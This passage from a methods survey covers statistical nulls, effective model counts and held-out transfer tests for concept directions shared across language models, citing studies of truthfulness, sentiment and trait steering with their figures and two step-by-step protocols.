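Researchers who estimate chance agreement by shuffling labels have to decide whether to give all models the same shuffle. Under a common shuffle, every model's direction tilts towards whatever one group of texts happens to contain more of, so the directions agree after mapping. Separate shuffles remove this agreement and give a lower chance level. Agreement that exceeds only this lower level may just mean that the models represent the same stories similarly. It has to exceed the level from common shuffles to show that the models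 agree on the concept more than on an arbitrary split of the texts. Researchers can also use the common shuffles to estimate $\kappa$, the cosine between the models' sampling errors in the formula for attenuation.

To estimate chance agreement from random directions, researchers draw a vector in each model with the same covariance as that model's hidden states, then map and pool the vectors as usual. Two such vectors have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt D$ if the models' main directions match. With the variances above, that is 0.14, about nine times the 0.016 for directions spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. But this chance level depends on which covariance is used. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) computed it from the vectors that a model uses to turn its final hidden state into word scores, and found that concept directions lay mostly where that covariance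 is small. Random vectors drawn from it would concentrate mostly in other directions, so the chance level would be too high.

Substituting another concept's direction avoids this problem because the replacement is also a real concept direction. The test becomes a retrieval task in which the matching concept has to give the highest cosine. With ten concepts, the p-value for a single concept cannot be lower than 1/10. To test whether matching concepts agree in general, one can shuffle all ten concept names in one model, which gives about 3.6 million possible arrangements.

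Randomising a model's weights tests whether a result depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports that a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from the hidden states of a language model with random weights. It also recommends milder nulls, such as resetting one block of layers or using a partly trained version, because each tests something different. For a pooled axis, researchers can run the pipeline on untrained copies of the models. Any agreement between these copies comes from the texts, the architecture or the pipeline.

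### A null that overturned its authors' hypothesis

Acharya and colleagues wanted to map concept directions from one language to another within the same model. Earlier theory suggested that the covariance of a model's output word vectors defines a geometry in which unrelated concepts are perpendicular. They therefore whitened each language's space with its own covariance, fitted a rotation between the whitened spaces, and undid the whitening in the target language's space. They expected this to work better than a plain rotation.

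To test whether the directions in the covariance mattered, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariances that kept the real eigenvalues, and so stretched space by the same amounts, but along random directions. They ran the procedure with real and fake covariances in 17 models and four language pairs, using five random seeds. The real version beat the plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons and the fake in 51.0 per cent, with a p-value of 0.95 for the difference. They had set out to confirm the hypothesis but reported finding no evidence for it.

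The average gain in cosine over a plain rotation was only 0.0009 with the real covariance and 0.0010 with the fake one, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. The test would be more informative where adjusting the variances clearly helps, as in Murphy and Brostow's steering test. If fake covariances with the same eigenvalues produced the same gain there, the gain would not come from the models' own main directions.

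### A procedure for pooled axes

1. Write down the models, the candidate layers, the penalties to try, the rules for excluding models and the one score to report, such as the average leave-one-out cosine.
2. Run the pipeline on the real data and record the score.
3. Choose the null that matches the claim and randomise the data accordingly. Repeat every step that depends on the randomised data, including the choice of layer and penalty. If only the labels change, maps fitted on neutral text can stay as they are.
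4. Do this 999 times and compute the p-value. Report the real score, the average and 95th percentile of the null scores, and the p-value together.
5. If the study covers several concepts, correct the p-values for the number of tests.

The reruns take little extra compute, because the models process each text only once. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles of linear CKA in 20 milliseconds per layer pair on one older graphics card. Shuffling the pairing under a Procrustes map takes longer, because each shuffle requires fitting a new rotation.

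Vicidomini tested a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B in this way, using 45 pairs of true and false sentences. At the best layer, the direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on held-out pairs. Vicidomini then randomly swapped the labels within pairs 200 times, searching all the layers again each time. The best AUROC from these runs averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in only 5 per cent of them. The direction's score is clearly above chance, although comparing it with 0.5 would have overstated the margin.

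However, this null covers only the layer search and the orientation. It doesn't test the direction against alternatives, because Vicidomini computed the direction as the first singular vector of the differences within pairs. Swapping labels only reverses some of those differences, which leaves the singular vector the same apart from its sign. With a difference of means, swapping labels would change the direction.

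### How many models count

A p-value from shuffled texts or labels applies only to the models in the pool. To draw a conclusion about language models in general, researchers have to treat those models as a sample, and related models are a poor sample.

Suppose each of $m$ models deviates from the average of all possible models by an error of the same size, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their mean is then $1+(m-1)r$ times as large as for independent models. The $m$ models are therefore worth only

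$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Consider twelve models in three families of four, with $r=0.8$ within each family and no correlation between families. Each family counts as 4/3.4, or 1.18 models, and the pool as about 3.5. If errors in different families also have a correlation of 0.3, the twelve count as only 2.1. Adding more models cannot raise the effective number above $1/r$, where $r$ is the average over all pairs.

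The correlation in this formula is not the cosine between two models' directions, because models that truly share a concept should have a high cosine. Only the extra similarity of relatives counts against them. If directions have an average cosine of $c_w$ within a family and $c_b$ between families, then

$$r=\frac{c_w-c_b}{1-c_b}$$

is the correlation between relatives' deviations from what all the families share. Vicidomini's comparison of truth directions gave similarities of 0.861 within families and 0.786 between them, so $r$ is about 0.35, and four relatives count as roughly two models.

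A base model and its instruction-tuned version are much closer than that. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared a per-token measure of attention across 67 models. Agreement was 0.968 between a base model and its tuned version, and 0.755 between models with different developers and training data. These figures give an $r$ of 0.87, so the two versions count as 1.07 independent models.

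This estimate cannot detect errors that all families share. If every developer trains on the same web pages, their models' common errors raise $c_b$ and look like genuine agreement. Shared training data weakens the argument that any capable model would develop the common truthfulness direction, but not the finding that today's models have it.

### Evidence that models depend on one another

Studies of models' mistakes suggest that the dependence between families can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models with similar correlations could not raise that number above about 2.6. A second estimate, which divides the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of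 the correlation matrix and does not assume equal correlations, gave 2.16. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. According to the paper, similar training text, the wording of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could all produce this correlation, so it may not all reflect dependence between models.

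The effective number of independent models can also be too low if researchers correlate answers instead of errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. But it compared the spread of their votes with the spread expected if every package were equally likely to get a yes. Models that correctly recognise the same packages would also vote alike, so the calculation counts some of their accuracy as dependence.

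The evidence on hidden states is clearest for models with a common base. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) used refusal directions to identify a model's ancestor. The directions of fine-tuned models had cosines of 0.68 to 0.93 with their base model's direction, without any alignment map, because fine-tuned models inherit the base model's coordinate system. A Llama model that DeepSeek distilled, or trained on another model's outputs, had cosines of 0.53 to 0.63 with four of five other Llama descendants. Independently trained models had cosines near zero, but that shows only that their coordinates differ.

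In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), steering vectors for ten traits helped to predict text from another version of the same OLMo-3 model, but did not carry over in the same way between model families. *REEF* (2024) uses similarity between models' representations as evidence that one model was derived from another. In its tests, CKA averaged 0.96 between a model and its derivatives and 0.24 between unrelated models.

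Company names don't reliably show which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared weights and found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that many developers train on text written by other companies' models, and that student models keep detectable traces of their teachers. So researchers should define a family by base model and known teachers, and group a distilled Llama with the other Llamas even if DeepSeek released it.

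Distillation does not seem necessary for agreement, though. Vicidomini predicted that the shared arrangement of truth directions would follow distillation lineage, but two models trained from scratch without a teacher ranked above both distilled families.

### Tests that respect families

Four models are too few for a conventional significance test across models. A sign-flip test reverses some of the models' directions and recomputes the agreement, on the assumption that unrelated directions are equally likely to point either way. Four directions have 16 patterns of signs, but reversing all of them leaves every pairwise cosine unchanged, so only eight patterns can give different agreement values. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/8, even if the real data give the highest agreement. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six independent models, for which the lowest possible p-value is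 1/32. If models from the same family have to be flipped together, twelve models in three families cannot give a p-value below 1/4.

Counting pairs instead of models hides this limit. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, but each model appears in 22 of them. Murphy and Brostow handled this well when they tested whether larger models agree more. They paired only models from different families, gave each pair of families its own baseline, and computed confidence intervals by resampling models. Kohli resampled the test items, and says the resulting interval describes only those nine judges.

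Differences between model families can also create a trend across models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested whether four measures of shared structure between languages predict how well a model transfers skills from English to other languages. They first shuffled the transfer scores freely among 21 models, then only within each of five families. For one measure, the p-value rose from 0.0001 to 0.405, so its correlation with transfer had mostly reflected differences between families. Only one of the four measures still correlated with transfer after all their controls.

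Related models can also inflate the leave-one-out cosine. If a pool contains four Llama models and researchers leave one out, the other three still pull the axis towards it. Researchers should leave out the whole family and build the axis from the remaining families, giving each equal weight. They should then average the cosines so that each family counts once.

*M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, measured an example of this leak. It selected sentences that a panel of models from five companies had misjudged. When it kept only the sentences that would have qualified without a given company's model, scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effect also appeared in related models that had not been on the panel.

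### Dropping models after seeing the results

Removing the model that agrees least always raises the average agreement score. Suppose five models' scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. Dropping the lowest raises the expected average by 0.29 standard deviations, more than half the standard error of an average of four scores. The effect is larger when the score is a pairwise cosine, because each model contributes to several pairs.

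Researchers may have good reason to leave a model out if its concept direction is unreliable or separates the concept texts poorly within that model. Neither check involves other models, so researchers can set thresholds for both before they compute any agreement. Disagreement with the rest of the pool, such as Gemma's in Kim and Han's study, is not a valid reason, because agreement between models is what the study is meant to measure.

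Researchers who drop a model because it disagrees should report the results with and without it. They should also build the exclusion into the null by dropping the least similar model from every shuffled run before computing the score. This gives a fair p-value for the remaining models, but the conclusion then applies only to models like them, and researchers need a way to identify such models that doesn't rely on their agreement.

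## Trying the axis on a model that did not help to build it

A pooled axis can beat a fair chance level and still be useless in a new model. Researchers test this by leaving one model out of the pool, mapping the axis into it, and checking whether the axis detects the concept there or steers the model's answers. Success is stronger evidence than a high cosine, because nobody used the left-out model's labelled texts or behaviour to build the axis. But success does not prove that the models arrange concepts in the same shape, since a flexible map can transfer a useful vector between spaces of different shapes.

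Most published tests apply a single model's direction, rather than a pooled axis, to another model. These tests show whether concept directions transfer between models at all, which a pooled axis also requires.

### Why a working direction can have a low cosine

A cosine measures how close the carried direction is to the receiving model's own direction, but the effect of a steering vector depends on the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the hidden state. If $g$ is that gradient, adding a small vector $\delta$ changes the behaviour by about $g^{\top}\delta$. For example, suppose the behaviour depends only on the second coordinate of the hidden state, and the model's own difference of means is (3, 1). A carried direction of (−1, 3) has a cosine of 0 with the model's own direction, but steers three times as strongly as that direction at the same length.

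Sadeghi and Becker found a real case of this. They transferred two sentiment directions into Gemma, and these had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means vector but produced 72 and 70 per cent of that vector's steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so another vector can have a low cosine with it and still push the model the right way. The opposite happened in the "unsafe directions" note, where the shared axis ranked LLaMA-2-13B's prompts in the wrong order despite a reportedly high cosine.

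### What a flexible map contributes

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred hidden states of models A and B on the paired inputs. Rearranging the formula for the ridge map shows that it carries A's direction $v$ to

$$Wv = Y^{\top}\alpha,\qquad \alpha=(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}Xv.$$

The result is a weighted sum of B's hidden states, with one weight per text, and the weights come entirely from A. When the penalty is heavy, they are proportional to $Xv$, the scores that A's direction gives the texts. In effect, the weights are A's concept labels for the paired texts, and the map uses them to build a new direction from B's hidden states.

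This can work whenever B's hidden states vary consistently with A's labels, even if the distances between texts don't match. A rotation requires those distances to match, so a successful transfer by rotation is stronger evidence of a shared shape.

If the paired inputs include the labelled concept texts, the test is even less informative, because the map can then rebuild B's own direction. Even with neutral text, only B's labels and behaviour are new, since thousands of its hidden states are used to fit the map.

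### Steering towards single words

Murphy and Brostow provide the most detailed evidence on transfer by rotation, in a study from November 2026. Their vectors come from the Jacobian lens, a way of finding the direction at a given layer that most promotes a given word in the output. Let $h_{\ell,p}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $h_{L,p'}$ the final hidden state at the same or a later position. Averaging the derivatives over positions and texts gives a matrix $J_\ell$ and a vector $v_t$ for each word $t$:

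$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big],\qquad v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score word $t$ at the output. To first order, adding $\delta$ to the hidden states raises the word's score in proportion to $v_t^{\top}\delta$.

These vectors reached a CKA of 0.78 across 23 language models. Shuffling the words gave 0.002, but that is too easy a comparison. The output vectors $u_t$ alone already had a CKA of 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the weights of every layer in ten of the models with random ones and kept the trained output vectors, the CKA was still 0.57. The layers' training therefore accounts for roughly 0.2 of the 0.78. Shared statistics about which words occur together explain little of the agreement, since removing them only lowered the CKA to 0.72.

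The steering test used 17 of the models, in 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each pair, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words, then used it to map the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. They excluded words that shared a stem with any of the 300 from the fitting set, but they didn't exclude words with related meanings, so a rotation tested on "dog" could have been fitted on "puppy".

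The rotation achieved 92 per cent of the best linear map's result in matching the side effects that the receiving model's own vector has on other words. The rotated vectors steered as strongly as the best linear map in late layers, where both raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6 nats, slightly more than the 17.3 nats from the model's own vector.

Murphy and Brostow's conclusion gives a range of 81 to 92 per cent in a sentence about language models, but the lower figures come from other kinds of receiver.

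| Receiver and measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector | Rotation as share of best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models: correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 by definition | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads images: names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% | 104% |
| SDXL, an image generator: draws the new object, 40 classes | 55% | 66% | 89% | 83% |
| SDXL, 229 further classes | 26% | 32% | not given | 81% |
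| Image classifiers, vectors from language models: rise in score (nats) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 | 84% |
| Language models, vectors from image classifiers: rise in score (nats) | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 | 85% |

The fourth column matters more than the last. Between image classifiers and language models, the rotation has about 85 per cent of the effect of the best linear map, but that map has only about a quarter of the effect of the receiver's own vector.

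The study has three main controls. A random direction shows the effect of any push of that size. A rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs tests whether the map alone pushes vectors towards influential directions. The receiver's own vector gives a realistic upper limit. The shuffled rotation failed between language models, and in SDXL none of the control vectors produced the new object in more than 0.2 per cent of images. These results rule out the map as the sole cause of the transfer.

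However, a vector can be close to the right one in another model and still have different effects in the two models. In two models from different families, the side effects of each model's own vector for the same word correlated at only about 0.45 in late layers. So two models may promote "dog" in similar ways but differ a good deal in what else changes.

Vectors for single words are also easier to transfer between models than directions for behaviour. In a smaller test, Murphy and Brostow extracted seven personality traits from four instruction-tuned models as differences of mean hidden states. They transferred these vectors between model families using rotations fitted on the hidden states of 6,000 words, excluding words related to the traits. The transferred vectors had 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors (confidence interval 38 to 78 per cent). This figure is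 a better guide than the 92 per cent for someone building a concept axis.

### Detecting and steering at equal side effects

In another study from November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They took truthfulness directions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and sentiment directions from Yelp reviews. The table shows each carried direction's performance as a share of the performance of the receiving model's own direction. Detection performance is measured as AUROC above chance.

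| From → to | Truthfulness, detection | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, detection | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering averaged 66 per cent. If the 12 cases were independent, steering would do worse than detection in at least 11 of them by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the cases involve only three models, and each case shares a model with most of the others.

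Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a share of at least 80 per cent strong and one below 50 per cent weak. By this rule, one case (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) shared detection but not steering, two sentiment cases shared both, and nine were inconclusive because steering fell between the thresholds. The rule is oddly strict. It counts 91 per cent for detection and 62 per cent for steering as inconclusive because it classifies each share separately and does not test the difference between them.

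The AUROC scale also makes detection look better preserved than it is. With normally distributed scores, $\text{AUROC}=\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d'$ is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that loses a third of its $d'$ still has an AUROC of 0.895, so it keeps 84 per cent of its performance above chance. The carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their $d'$, and on this measure steering did worse than detection in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with 11 under AUROC. The gap between detection and steering was clearer for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Probes kept 82 to 92 per cent of their $d'$, while steering kept 30 to 79 per cent of the effect that the receiving model's own direction had on how often it declined to answer.

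The maps may account for some of the steering loss. They explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent in the concept texts. The choice of direction also matters. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker also carried a difference of means that they had partly corrected for the variation within each group of texts. It had about 62 to 85 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own corrected direction. It had 79 to 120 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's ordinary difference of means, but that comparison overstates the transfer because the receiving models' own corrected directions were 21 to 42 per cent stronger than their ordinary ones.

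### Earlier successes

The positive results from 2025 mostly come from easier settings. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. They fitted a linear map with a constant term on ten million tokens of general text, adding chat data for the instruction-tuned models. A refusal vector from the small model reduced refusals in the large one about as much as the large model's own vector did.

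Their evidence for other behaviours is weaker. They scored multiple-choice questions by how strongly the model preferred one answer, then correlated the scores under the carried vector with those under the large model's own vector. With no steering, the two sets of scores are identical and the correlation is 1. With weak steering, it stays close to 1 even if the carried vector is useless. Correlating the *changes* in the scores would avoid this. Their formula also adds the map's constant to each carried vector. The constant should cancel for a displacement, and adding it would give all the carried vectors an extra component in common.

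In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted their map by least squares on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, without using any hidden states. They then applied it to steering vectors from the hidden layers, and report that vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could steer the 8-billion-parameter version. Output vectors are probes, and a map fitted on probes should transfer steering vectors well only if the two spaces differ by roughly a rotation, so the result is indirect evidence that they do.

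Lee and colleagues also found that the Gemma 2 models have token embeddings arranged less similarly to each other than is usual for models in the same family. Bello and colleagues nevertheless transferred steering vectors between two Gemma 2 models, using a more flexible map. This may mean that a vector can remain useful when mapped between spaces of different shapes, although the models' hidden layers could be more alike than their embeddings.

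Huang and colleagues found that their linear maps also worked for concepts they were not fitted on, so the maps had not simply memorised the fitting concepts. But according to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with such maps at about the same time, despite fitting them on the same data that supplied the steering vectors.

### Weak and negative results

In tests on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, probes transferred much less well between model families than within one. A probe moved from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B recognised sports news with 97 per cent accuracy, close to the 98.6 per cent of the larger model's own probe. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 71 per cent for sports news, 64 per cent for toxicity and about 50 per cent (chance level) for sentiment.

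Small models may have less in common, but the result comes from only one pair of model families. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's AUROC does not. If the map shifts every score by the same amount, accuracy can fall to chance while the ranking of the texts stays perfect. The fit may also have been poor, because a map fitted on the news texts themselves had an accuracy of only 50 per cent, even though this should have given it an advantage.

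In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) gave Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the same questions, which require combining several facts from a passage. They fitted a linear map from the small model's hidden states to the large one's, and the mapped states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the large model's own. They then inserted the mapped states into the large model while it answered.

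| What they inserted into Pythia-410M | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own hidden states | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the mapped states, added to its own | 9.3% |
| The mapped states, in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The mapped states, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Mapped states from the wrong question | 0.6% |

The improvement from 8.8 to 9.3 per cent was within the margin of error. The mapped states were far too short, averaging 0.85 in length compared with about 69 for the model's own states, but rescaling them hardly helped.

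This result is a reason not to trust a cosine of 0.97. Because of anisotropy, such a high cosine can hide large errors in the small part of a hidden state that distinguishes one text from another. But the experiment provides little evidence about concept directions. The large model had already read the whole passage, so it is unclear what the smaller model could have added. Passing the information as ordinary text did not help either, with 8.3 per cent correct. Replacing a whole hidden state also requires thousands of coordinates to be right at once, while steering only adds one vector to the existing state.

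Much of the disagreement among these studies therefore comes from differences in how they used the map. Ranking texts along a direction can work even when the map has large errors, but steering requires a more accurate map, and replacing a hidden state requires an almost exact one. Transfer is also easier within a model family than between families. A study cannot show how much of a success or failure is due to the concept unless it compares the mapped direction with a random direction, a direction from a shuffled map, and the receiving model's own direction.

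### A protocol for the held-out test

1. Leave the target model and its whole family out of the pool. Do not use them to choose the concept texts, the layer depth or the penalty either. Repeat the test with each family left out in turn, and report every result.

2. Fix the sign of the axis from the labels of the models in the pool. If it turns out to be reversed in the target, report an AUROC below 0.5 and do not flip the axis.

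3. Fit the map between the target and the shared space on neutral text. Report how much variance it explains in new neutral text and in the concept texts. If the second figure is much lower, a failed transfer may be the map's fault. Use a rotation as well as ridge, and choose the transfer rule in advance according to whether the axis is for detection or steering.

4. Compare the axis with the target's own direction, which shows how much performance the transfer loses. Also run a random direction, a mapped direction for an unrelated concept and a map fitted on shuffled pairs.

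5. Compare the axis with directions carried from single models. If one model's direction does just as well, the pooling has added nothing. In Kim and Han's detection test, for example, training on Qwen alone was almost as good as training on four models. Use the average over the single models, or name one in advance, because the best of several after the fact has an unfair advantage.

6. Compare steering vectors at equal side effects. A vector can seem more powerful only because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker measured the disruption on a set $N$ of neutral sentences by

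$$K=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For small pushes, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated the effect along $\sqrt K$. If a vector has an effect of 0.2 at $K=0.001$ and 0.4 at $K=0.004$, its effect at $K=0.00225$ is about 0.3.

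Using the same relative strength in every model does not replace measuring how much steering disrupts each one. Gemma's hidden states had a norm of about 40,000 at the layer used, compared with 10 for Llama and 40 for Qwen. A push of a tenth of that norm disrupted Gemma about 100 times as much as a push of a hundredth, the strength chosen for it. Steering that causes little disruption on neutral sentences can still disrupt the task, so researchers should also check the quality of the steered answers.

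7. Set the detection threshold separately in each model. Scores can have a different average and spread in the target, so a cut-off from the pool may flag everything or nothing. One option is to take a few thousand ordinary texts that almost certainly lack the concept and choose the threshold that 1 per cent of them exceed. This needs no labelled examples of the concept. Then report the share of concept texts that the detector catches at that threshold, because AUROC alone can sound better than the detector is. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 means catching only about half of them.
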